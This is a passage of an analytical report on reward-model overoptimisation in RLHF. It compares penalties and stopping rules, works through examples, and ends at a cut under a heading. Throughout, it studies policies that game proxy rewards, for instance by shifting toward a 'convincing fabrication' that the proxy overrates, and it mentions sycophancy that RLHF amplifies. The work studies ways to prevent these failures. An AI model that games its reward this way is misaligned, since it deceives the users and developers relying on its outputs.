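Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always the best for it. In reinforcement learning, the distances between scores matter too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. The minimum time for any reward to rise by a given amount scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

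They made a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11 by squeezing a gold reward's scores together without changing their order. Training against this model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training against ordinary proxies, such as one with a variance of 0.63 that ranked only 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. For the first few passes through the data, training against some proxies even raised the gold reward more than training against the gold reward did.

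After one pass, the correlations with the gain in gold reward were:

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| Variance of its scores | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative signs are no cause for alarm, because the comparison covered only a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues had built to be both perfectly accurate and slow. The comparison was also made early, after one pass. In longer runs, training on a proxy made the gold reward level off sooner than training on the gold reward itself did, and sometimes made it fall. Training on more accurate reward models also generally reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence.

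The economists' distinction between scaling and alignment helps explain this. A measure that hardly responds to effort may still be perfectly aligned, and a firm that uses it can pay a higher piece rate to compensate. Likewise, a developer whose reward model is accurate but has low variance can train for longer or relax the penalty. Neither change makes up for an inaccurate reward model. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward for every language model, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce a higher gold reward.

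Accuracy also has the weakness of counting every error equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors do no harm and others help. In the simple policies they analyse, training strengthens a response at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other responses have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. Training therefore strengthens the best response at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016 and the mediocre one at 0.20 × 1.42 ≈ 0.28, more than seventeen times as fast.

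The policy therefore moves to the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 prevents this delay. In one of their experiments, a real language model had to satisfy two constraints, one much easier than the other. When the model earned half the reward for each constraint, it could end up learning only the easy one. When it earned nothing for satisfying only one, it learned both.

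Errors on very rare responses are also harmless, but only for a limited training time. The proof requires these responses to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts, so a heavily optimised policy may eventually produce them.

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to improve the accuracy measure. Their version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to favour it. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative.

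### The gold model is a stand-in too

Most of these curves and correlations treat one neural network's judgement as the truth when assessing another. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that people's preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully, and that a small proxy similarly cannot fully capture a large gold model. This setup reproduces the error that comes from a proxy's limited capacity, but it leaves out the error that arises when labels differ from what people really want, as when an annotator picks a response that only looks right.

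In the riddle, the search up to n = 30,000 ended with the pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, the sponge.

Some studies avoid the problem by using a different measure. Malik and colleagues used standard tests of language models, many of which have answers that a program can check. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained language models against various reward models and had people on a large crowdsourcing platform compare the results, to find out which of 12 metrics best predicted their judgements. Tests like this are expensive, which is why Gao and colleagues used a gold model.

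Gao and colleagues also warn that their results may not transfer to real settings because reward models resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, optimisation will lengthen the answers and raise both rewards, even after people stop finding the extra length useful. The gold reward would then peak later than people's satisfaction, and a developer who stopped at the measured peak would already have optimised too far.

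## Proxy–gold correlation as the same cosine

Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to finished experiments, so the coefficients describe how gold reward responded to optimisation but don't explain it. In the multitask model of pay, the cosine of the angle between v and p explains how value responds to an incentive. The correlation r between proxy and gold reward is also a cosine, and it explains how gold reward responds to optimisation in the same way, as long as optimisation is weak. The derivation below is original to this report, though each step is standard.

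### Responses as tasks

Training a policy on a single prompt can only move probability from some responses to others. Treat each response as a task, and the change in its probability as effort on that task. Let m and m̃ be the average gold and proxy rewards under the base policy π₀. Each response y then has one entry in each of three vectors:

$$v_y=\sqrt{\pi_0(y)}\,\big(R(y)-m\big),\qquad p_y=\sqrt{\pi_0(y)}\,\big(\tilde R(y)-\tilde m\big),\qquad a_y=\frac{\pi(y)-\pi_0(y)}{\sqrt{\pi_0(y)}}.$$

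Subtracting the averages is harmless because probabilities always add up to one, so a constant added to every response's reward cannot change which policy is best. The square roots give each response a weight equal to its base probability when we multiply v by p. The product v·p is then the covariance of the two rewards under the base policy, and the lengths of the vectors are the standard deviations σ_gold and σ_proxy. Therefore

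$$\cos\theta=\frac{v\cdot p}{|v|\,|p|}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\text{gold}}\,\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}=r.$$

The third vector, a, corresponds to the agent's list of efforts. The gain in gold reward over the base policy equals v·a, and the chi-squared divergence equals |a|². For small changes, the KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence, so it corresponds to the economists' cost of effort, ½|a|².

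When β is small, reweighting the base policy by e^(βR̃) makes a approximately βp, just as an agent with a piece rate of b chooses a = bp. It follows that

$$\text{gold gain}\approx\beta\,r\,\sigma_{\text{gold}}\,\sigma_{\text{proxy}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\beta^2\sigma_{\text{proxy}}^2.$$

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) contains the same approximation for KL and also treats the covariance as an inner product.

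Now suppose that each unit of KL divergence costs the developer one unit of gold reward. The surplus is the gold gain minus the KL divergence, and it is largest at

$$\beta^*=r\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{gold}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}.$$

This is the multitask formula without risk, where the best strength is alignment times scaling. It is also the slope from a regression of gold reward on proxy reward. The surplus at β* is ½r²σ²_gold, and the first-best surplus, which the developer would get by training on the gold reward, is ½σ²_gold. The developer therefore gets a share r² of the first-best surplus, which is Budde's squared cosine. If r = 0.6, σ_gold = 1 and σ_proxy = 2, the best β is 0.3 and the share is 36%, the same as for the university that paid only for publications.

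Unlike Baker's 1992 formula, this regression has an intercept. In Baker's model, the best piece rate could be positive even with a correlation of −1, because more effort was worth something in every state. But a policy can't make all its responses more likely, so if r is negative, a little optimisation lowers gold reward.

### Correlation within a prompt

Gibbons objects that shared luck can make a measure and value move together. This objection doesn't apply to r for a single prompt, because the rewards of the responses are the marginal products of moving probability towards them. But it does apply to one correlation calculated over many prompts.

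Suppose a chatbot receives easy and hard prompts equally often, and the proxy and gold rewards both average 3 on easy prompts and −3 on hard ones. For each prompt, the base policy has two equally likely responses, and the one with a proxy reward 2 units higher has a gold reward 2 units lower. Across all prompts and responses, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.8. Yet optimising the proxy lowers gold reward on every prompt, because the policy can change its responses but not the difficulty of the prompts. Difficulty plays the same role as the business cycle in Gibbons's example.

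For a chatbot, the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use pools the prompts in this way. The pooled correlation is also partly arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons, because adding a different constant to its scores for each prompt can change the correlation without making the model better or worse.

The remedy is to subtract each prompt's averages first. If the developer uses the same β for every prompt, the best small β is the average within-prompt covariance divided by the average within-prompt variance of the proxy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same average of within-prompt covariances to determine whether weak optimisation will make a model agree more often with users' false beliefs.

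### Who pays for the divergence

A firm has to pay its agent for his effort, but a developer doesn't pay for KL divergence itself. Computing costs depend on how long training lasts, and two equally long runs can end at very different KL divergences. The penalty of one unit of gold reward per unit of KL was therefore an assumption made to match the contract problem. If the penalty is w instead, the best β, when small, is rσ_gold/(wσ_proxy), which grows without limit as w approaches zero.

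A gold reward that covers everything people want already counts the loss of any good qualities of the base policy that training might destroy. Adding a KL penalty to account for that loss would count it twice.

Many developers train without a KL penalty. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trains a model this way using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the reward for each attempt with the average for several attempts at the same task. The model stays fairly close to its starting point only because training limits the size of each update and stops after 34 updates.

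Some economic models treat effort as a change of probabilities. In *An analytically solvable principal-agent model*, Mattsson and Weibull (2023) let the agent choose any probability distribution over outcomes, with some requiring more effort than others. Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes give the agent the same freedom in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*. In a related model of project financing, *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt*, Hebert (2018) finds that the variance of a security's payoff summarises the welfare losses from excessive risk-taking and lax effort. The KL approximation above has a similar form, since it equals β²/2 times the variance of the proxy reward. These models are closer to reward learning than the example of the scientist and his patents, but their agents still dislike effort and the principal still has to take account of that.

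To see how much depends on the price, suppose that gold and proxy reward are jointly normal under the base policy. Optimisation then raises the average proxy reward by βσ²_proxy and leaves the variances and the correlation unchanged. The approximations above become exact for every β, which gives

$$\text{gold gain}=r\,\sigma_{\text{gold}}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

If r is positive, gold reward never falls as KL divergence grows. A poor proxy only slows progress. With r = 0.5, the policy needs four times the KL divergence to reach the same gold reward as with a perfect proxy. In the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, this corresponds roughly to β_fit = 0 and α = 1.4r.

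The best β depends on how the developer treats KL:

| Treatment of KL | Best β | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| A price of one | rσ_gold/σ_proxy | r²σ²_gold |
| A limit of K | √(2K)/σ_proxy | rσ_gold√(2K) |
| Neither | No finite best | No limit |

Only the first row contains the economists' result that a less aligned measure calls for a weaker incentive. The second row is the problem as Aouad and colleagues set it up, and there the developer should use the whole KL allowance for any positive correlation, however low. With normal rewards and no penalty on KL, r affects how much the developer gains but not how hard she should optimise.

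### A fixed budget of effort

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem by giving the AI agent a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, to divide among the aspects of quality. Effort within that budget doesn't itself reduce the agent's payoff, and there is no participation constraint. Effort on each aspect has diminishing returns, and the evaluation covers only some aspects.

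The agent behaves as if it cared partly about the evaluation and partly about true value. If an aspect has true weight w_i and weight r_i in the evaluation, the agent gives it weight λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i, where λ is the "alignment gap". An aspect outside the evaluation has r_i = 0, so it gets only (1 − λ)w_i. Because λ is above zero, the agent never achieves the first-best division of effort and puts too little into what the evaluation leaves out.

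Suppose accuracy and pleasantness each have a true weight of 1, the evaluation covers only pleasantness, and λ is ½. If quality in each aspect is the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent divides its budget as follows.

| Evaluation weight on pleasantness | Effort on pleasantness | Effort on accuracy | Share of first-best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 95% |
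| 3 | 94% | 6% | 86% |

In this model, the best incentive strength is zero. The agent uses its whole budget with or without an evaluation, and without one it divides the budget correctly because it then cares only about true value. Because the budget is fixed, a stronger incentive can no longer bring more effort, which removes the trade-off that gave the piece rate its best level. If λ were 1, so that the agent cared only about the evaluation, multiplying all the evaluation's weights by ten would have no effect.

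A model like this can still predict which aspects an agent will neglect. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium* proposes a distortion index, the agent's weight on an aspect divided by the aspect's true weight, which developers could estimate before releasing a model. According to one of the paper's corollaries, the agent over-invests in an aspect whenever its index is above 1, but this is wrong when there are more than two aspects. With three equally valuable aspects and indices of 1.1, 3 and 0.5, the agent in the example would put only 12% of its effort into the first, although the first-best share is a third. With a fixed budget, the effect of an aspect's index depends on how it compares with the other indices.

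The paper also argues that giving an agent more tools makes the problem worse, because each pair of tools can create a new aspect of quality while evaluation usually grows more slowly. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects and 20 create at least 210. If all aspects are equally valuable and the evaluation covers one per tool, going from 10 tools to 20 lowers the cosine from 0.43 to 0.31. The concern is real, though many of the new aspects could be worth very little. The argument is weaker where it treats a single overall score as covering just one aspect, since such a score can be perfectly aligned with true value however many tasks there are.

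### Why risk drops out

The contract formula also has a factor for risk, which has no counterpart in ordinary training. The training objective contains only the average proxy reward, so the policy is risk-neutral, and an even chance of scoring 1 or 4 is as good as a certain 2.5. Random grader errors that average out to zero for each response make the best policy harder to learn but don't change it.

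Developers could train a policy to be risk-averse. *Avalon-M1* (2026) bases its training signal on the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. Under that rule, a certain final wealth of 2.2 is better than an even chance of 1 or 4. The model's training method, a variant of GRPO, ranks attempts with a rank correlation of 0.96 to the Kelly ranking, compared with 0.82 for GRPO itself. Such a policy would learn different behaviour from a risk-neutral one, but the developer still wouldn't have to compensate it for bearing risk.

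### Why gold reward turns down

With no price on KL and no risk, something else has to produce the peak that Gao and colleagues observed. The correlation r describes the base policy, and it can change as the policy moves. To see how, differentiate the best policy with respect to β. Each response's probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\pi_\beta(y)}{d\beta}=\pi_\beta(y)\big(\tilde R(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\tilde R]\big).$$

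Multiplying by the gold reward and adding over responses gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[R]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(R,\tilde R).$$

Gold reward rises as long as its covariance with the proxy under the current policy is positive, so it can peak at a finite β only where that covariance falls to zero.

The same calculation extends the earlier formula beyond small β. The KL divergence grows at the rate β times the variance of the proxy under the current policy. If the developer charges a price of w for KL, the best β therefore satisfies

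$$w\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(R,\tilde R)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\beta}(\tilde R)}.$$

The right-hand side is again the regression slope of gold on proxy, now calculated under the optimised policy. If the price is zero, the best β is where this slope is zero, but at any positive price the developer should stop optimising while the slope is still positive.

A small example shows how a good correlation can coexist with an early peak. Suppose a model has three possible responses to a question:

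| Response | Base probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | 0.499 | 1 | 1 |
| Convincing fabrication | 0.001 | 3 | −5 |

Under the base policy the correlation is 0.88, because the fabrication is so rare that it hardly affects the correlation. As β increases, the rewards change as follows.

| β | Probability of fabrication | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward | Correlation under this policy |
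|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.502 | 0.494 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.630 | 0.603 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.755 | 0.669 | 0.15 |
| 1.13 | 1.4% | 0.788 | 0.673 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 1.067 | 0.364 | −0.79 |

At first, the policy mostly shifts from evasive to sound responses, as the developer wants. But the fabrication's probability grows fastest, and at β = 1.13 its added harm cancels the added benefit of further optimisation. Beyond about 1.83, the policy is worse than the base policy. With a KL penalty of weight one, the best β would be 0.65. The small-β formula, which uses the base policy's regression slope, would have given 0.92.

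The base correlation does not determine whether or where gold reward peaks. If the rewards were jointly normal with the same correlation of 0.88, there would be no peak. If the fabrication were a thousand times rarer, the correlation would be 0.9999, but gold reward would still peak, at β = 3.53, and eventually approach −5.

The peak also depends on the optimisation method. In the same example, best-of-n sampling does best at n = 7, with an average gold reward of 0.950 and a KL divergence of 0.65. The exponentially reweighted policy at β = 2 has a similar KL divergence, 0.61, but an average gold reward of only 0.364. Best-of-7 can make a response at most seven times as likely, however high its proxy reward, whereas the reweighted policy at β = 2 makes the fabrication 88 times as likely.

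Shapira and colleagues prove a formula for the whole change from the base policy, rather than the slope at one point. The average of any bounded quantity g, which could be the gold reward, changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\,e^{\beta\tilde R}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta\tilde R}\big]}.$$

They point out that, as β grows, a few rare responses with very high proxy rewards can dominate the covariance and reverse its sign, as the fabrication does in the example.

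Laidlaw and colleagues report the same pattern in five simulated tasks, including insulin dosing, pandemic policy and RLHF. The proxy correlated positively with true reward under each base policy, but optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered true reward in every task. In RLHF, true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2.

### Finding the peak

Real training doesn't follow the exponential formula exactly, but a covariance still determines the change at each step. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For any fixed property of responses, the change in its average equals the covariance between that property and the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. A training step therefore raises average gold reward exactly when it tends to favour responses with above-average gold reward.

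They tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with hints from a supposed user that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. Only correct answers earned a reward. The covariances, summed over 100 updates, closely matched the change in how much a wrong hint influenced the model. Since the equation is an identity, this mainly shows that a modest sample is enough to estimate the covariance. The calculation can't forecast the change, because it needs the model's probabilities after each update as well as before.

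*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the covariance to choose a stopping point. It studies soft best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and picks one at random, favouring those with higher proxy scores. The scores are first converted to percentiles. If gold reward peaks as this preference gets stronger, it does so where gold reward and the proxy percentile have zero covariance among the selected responses. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates the gold reward from a sample and solves for that point. It also handles ordinary best-of-n, where the condition differs slightly.

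In one test, the proxy equaled the gold reward except among the responses with the highest proxy scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower gold reward. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, choosing the best preference strength raised gold reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Other tests used proxies trained on comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels flipped. When gold reward rose and then fell, the method found the peak. When the proxy was always at odds with gold reward, the best choice was to leave the base policy unchanged.

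Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that is too broad: for any bounded gold reward, they claim, average gold reward has at most one peak or trough as optimisation increases. A counterexample is a gold reward of 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy and above the 99.9th, and zero elsewhere. Under best-of-n, average gold reward rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45 and rises again to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The theorem holds for best-of-n if gold reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy percentile increases. Otherwise, a point where the slope of average gold reward is zero may be a trough or the lower of two peaks.

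A developer who wants to use the covariance condition needs gold rewards for a sample of responses, perhaps from people or from a much more expensive reward model. She can calculate the covariance at each β by reweighting the base policy's responses by e^(βR̃), without training a new policy each time. But the sample has to include the responses that make gold reward fall. Khalaf and colleagues had 12,600 responses to each prompt. In the three-response example, a sample of that size would include about 13 copies of the fabrication, but a sample of 500 would have a 61% chance of including none. If it included none, gold reward would appear to keep rising towards 1, however large β became.

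## Setting the penalty from the correlation

To find the peak of gold reward directly, a developer needs a sample that includes the rare harmful responses. Laidlaw and colleagues ask how much optimisation she can justify if she knows only the correlation r under the base policy. Their bar for success is low, because they call a proxy hackable only if the policy that maximises it has a lower gold reward than the base policy. In the earlier example with an evasive response, a sound one and a convincing fabrication, the policy therefore counts as hacking the proxy only beyond β = 1.83, although gold reward peaks at β = 1.13.

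### A guarantee from the correlation

Let G be the rise in average proxy reward over the base policy, in units of σ_proxy, and let D be the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\text{gold gain}}{\sigma_{\text{gold}}}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,D\Big).$$

To see why, rescale both rewards to have mean zero and variance one under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the gold reward plus an error with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy at distance D can raise the error's average by at most √(1 − r²) D. Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the gold reward.

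Apart from r, the developer can estimate everything in the brackets without a single gold reward. If the result is positive, her policy is better than the base policy. She should therefore maximise the average proxy reward minus λD, where

$$\lambda=\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

### The tangent rule

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives a sharper guarantee by calculating the exact worst case over all gold rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. The paper uses Lagrange multipliers, but the same answer follows in a few lines from the vectors p (proxy), v (gold) and a (change in policy).

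The length of a is D, and the angle θ between p and v satisfies cos θ = r. Let φ be the angle between a and p. The change in policy then has a part along the proxy, of length D cos φ = G, and a part across it, of length D sin φ = √(D² − G²). The gold reward splits in the same way:

$$\frac{v}{|v|}=r\,\frac{p}{|p|}+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;u,$$

where u is a vector of length one at right angles to p. The developer knows r but nothing about u. The gold gain, in units of σ_gold, is rG + √(1 − r²)(u·a). In the worst case u points exactly against the part of a that lies across the proxy, so

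$$\frac{\text{gold gain}}{\sigma_{\text{gold}}}\;\ge\;rG-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D^2-G^2}\;=\;D\cos(\theta+\varphi).$$

Gold reward is certain to rise if θ and φ add up to less than 90 degrees. Dividing the worst case by r gives an objective to maximise in training, G − tan θ √(D² − G²). The weight on the penalty is tan θ = √(1 − r²)/r.

In terms of the same angles, the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is D(cos φ − sin θ)/cos θ. This is positive under the same condition, so both results identify the same policies as certain improvements, but the Laidlaw bound can understate the gain. If r is 0.5 and the policy moves exactly along the proxy, the worst case is a gain of 0.5D, while the Laidlaw bound gives only 0.27D. It is lower because its penalty applies to the whole change in policy, including the part along the proxy, which can do no harm when r is positive.

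| r | θ | Weight on D (σ_proxy = 1) | Weight on the part across the proxy | Largest safe φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.48 | 64° |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.87 | 1.73 | 30° |
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.99 | 9.95 | 6° |

When r is 0.1, both rules require the policy to stay within about 6 degrees of the proxy's direction. Their weights, 9.95 and 0.99, differ because they multiply different distances.

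### How far the policy can go

Both penalties use the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so doubling a change in policy doubles the penalty as well as the gain. The rules therefore restrict the direction of the change but not its size. A policy that moves exactly in the direction of the proxy can keep moving that way until the probability of some response reaches zero.

In the three-response example, r is 0.88 and θ is 28 degrees. With three responses, only one direction is perpendicular to the proxy, and the gold reward and the KL-penalised policy happen to lie on opposite sides of the proxy, so the actual gain equals the worst-case gain. The policy turns further from the proxy as β rises. At β = 1.83, φ reaches 62 degrees, θ and φ add up to 90, and the gain falls to zero.

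The table compares the best that each penalty can achieve in this example.

| Policy | Evasive | Sound | Fabrication | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.494 |
| KL penalty, β = 1.13 | 24% | 74% | 1.4% | 0.673 |
| Root chi-squared, weight from r | 0% | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.936 |
| Tangent rule | 0% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.964 |

With a KL penalty, the developer can remove the evasive response only by raising β, which raises the fabrication's probability exponentially. Under the tangent rule, probabilities change linearly with the proxy reward, and the fabrication is only six times as likely as before when the evasive response disappears. The KL penalty that Gao and colleagues tested mostly acted like early stopping, but a penalty that changes the shape of the policy can do better than the peak of the curve, as it does here.

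A developer who keeps the KL penalty can still choose the β that maximizes the worst-case gain, assuming nothing about the gold reward except its correlation r with the proxy. If the proxy reward is normal under the base policy, then G = βσ_proxy and D² = e^(G²) − 1.

| r | Best βσ_proxy | KL divergence | Worst-case gain (in σ_gold) | Gain if gold reward is normal too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
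| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.0025 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

For small r, the best β is about r/(√2 σ_proxy), so it is proportional to the correlation, much as the best piece rate is proportional to the cosine. But KL divergence itself does no harm in this calculation. The developer limits it only because she does not know the direction of the gold reward. The resulting KL budgets are also tiny. Even at r = 0.9, the budget is 0.51, which is about what best-of-n sampling reaches with three samples.

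### Why the divergence covers states

A chatbot that answers one prompt makes a single choice, but an agent in a longer task makes many, and each affects the situations it faces later. For longer tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by the divergence between their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less.

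Suppose an agent starts in a good state and at every step has a 1% chance of slipping into a bad state, where it stays. Every step also has a 1% chance of being the last. The agent spends about half its time in the good state. If training raises the chance of slipping to 2%, that share falls to about a third. The chi-squared divergence is 0.01 for a single decision in the good state, but 0.11 for the share of time spent in each state. If each step were a tenth as long and both chances were a tenth as large, the divergence per decision would fall to 0.001, but the share of time in the good state would still fall from about half to about a third.

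Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a penalty on action probabilities alone can fail for every r between 0 and 1, and for any penalty in a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared. In each case, there is some task in which a policy scores better than the base policy on the penalised objective but has a lower gold reward. The same problem occurs in their insulin simulation, where a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks close to the base policy in its actions but leads to blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

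For a chatbot that answers single prompts, the two kinds of divergence are equal. The KL versions remain equal if each word fragment the model writes is treated as a separate action, because every sequence of fragments leads to a different state. This equality no longer holds when a language model works as an agent and its next input depends on what a tool or user sends back.

### Results in five tasks

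Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in each of five tasks with both divergences, over actions and over states. In one task not described earlier, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid. The proxy gives it extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to it to be watered. In the language-model task, the policy has 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy it was trained on has 70 million, and the reward model that supplied the gold reward has 8 billion. The table gives the median gold reward over five runs at the best penalty weight. The last column uses the divergence over states alone or over states and actions together, whichever did better.

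| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | Chi-squared, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.68 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions |

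Penalising states instead of actions mattered more than the choice of divergence. In the insulin task, a KL penalty over states and actions scored −48.9, nearly as good as chi-squared. In the pandemic task, the best KL penalty over states scored −10.24, better than chi-squared.

For the language model, the difference between 16.81 and 16.94 is small compared with the variation between runs. Chi-squared's more useful advantage was that its weight needed less tuning. The median gold reward stayed above the base policy's over a hundredfold range of chi-squared weights, but at only two neighbouring KL weights, about a factor of three apart. When another language model compared the trained policy's answers with the base policy's, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs won between 12% and 54%, so at least one was judged much worse than the base policy.

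These experiments support the form of the penalty more than the formula for its weight. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of weights and reported the one with the highest gold reward, rather than setting the weight from the correlation between the two rewards. A developer without gold rewards cannot do this. In all four simulations the best weight was 0.2σ_proxy, the value the formula gives for r = 0.98. For the language model they penalised the chi-squared divergence itself rather than its square root, so the formula does not apply there.

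Liu and colleagues trained policies on their worst-case objective in the same five tasks. They tried several values of r and chose the one with the best worst-case result. The worst cases below are in standard deviations of gold reward under the base policy.

| Task | r chosen | Gold reward: base | Gold: Laidlaw's penalty | Gold: worst-case training | Worst case: Laidlaw's penalty | Worst case: worst-case training |
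|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Worst-case training greatly improved the worst case in four of the five tasks. On the actual gold reward, it beat the base policy in all five but did worse than the earlier penalty in three, because it also guarded against gold rewards that did not occur.

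Every worst case in the table is still negative. The base policy's worst case is exactly zero, because it has not changed, so a policy that maximised the objective could not score below zero. Training evidently fell short of that maximum. One likely reason is that both groups have to estimate the ratio of the new policy's occupancy measure to the base policy's, because they cannot calculate it directly in these simulations. They estimate it with a discriminator, a second neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. When Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator more thoroughly, the earlier method's worst case improved too, from −27.5 to −8.8 in the insulin task.

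They got the worst case above zero by assuming more about the gold reward. In one variant, they assumed it was a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. Among gold rewards of this form, the worst case was a gain of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. But this guarantee depended on having the right list of features. When they evaluated the same policies with the features of the actual gold reward, which include commute time and political cost, the worst cases were −0.12 and −0.17.

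### Stopping at an angle

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) had already used the angle between the proxy and gold rewards to decide when to stop optimising. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces. An optimiser that takes the steepest path moves straight in the direction of the proxy reward until it hits a face, where the policy has stopped taking some action altogether. It then moves along that face, at a wider angle to the proxy, until it reaches the next one. If the angle between the rewards is less than 90 degrees, gold reward rises until the optimiser hits the first face and can fall only after it changes direction.

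Their rule is to stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. If the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy, this means stopping when cos φ < sin θ, which is equivalent to θ + φ exceeding 90 degrees. This is the same condition as before, applied to each step instead of the whole change in policy. They also derive an objective that penalises the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the proxy, with weight tan θ.

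Their geometry differs in not weighting distances by the base policy. Moving one percentage point of probability to a response counts the same whether the response was common or very rare. In the three-response example, this reverses the sign of the correlation, which is 0.88 when each response is weighted by its base probability but −0.88 when all three are weighted equally. A policy that started by giving each response a third of the time would lose gold reward from the first step. An angle in this geometry therefore takes full account of the fabrication, but the developer needs to know how the rewards compare over all possible behaviour, which is much harder to find out than a correlation over what the base policy usually does.

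Karwowski and colleagues tested their rule in small simulated environments, producing 30,400 results. Gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, and in four cases out of five there had been no fall to prevent. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the gold reward. A developer who overestimates the angle stops too early but remains safe, while underestimating it may in the worst case make the rule no better than unrestricted optimisation.

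### Knowing the correlation

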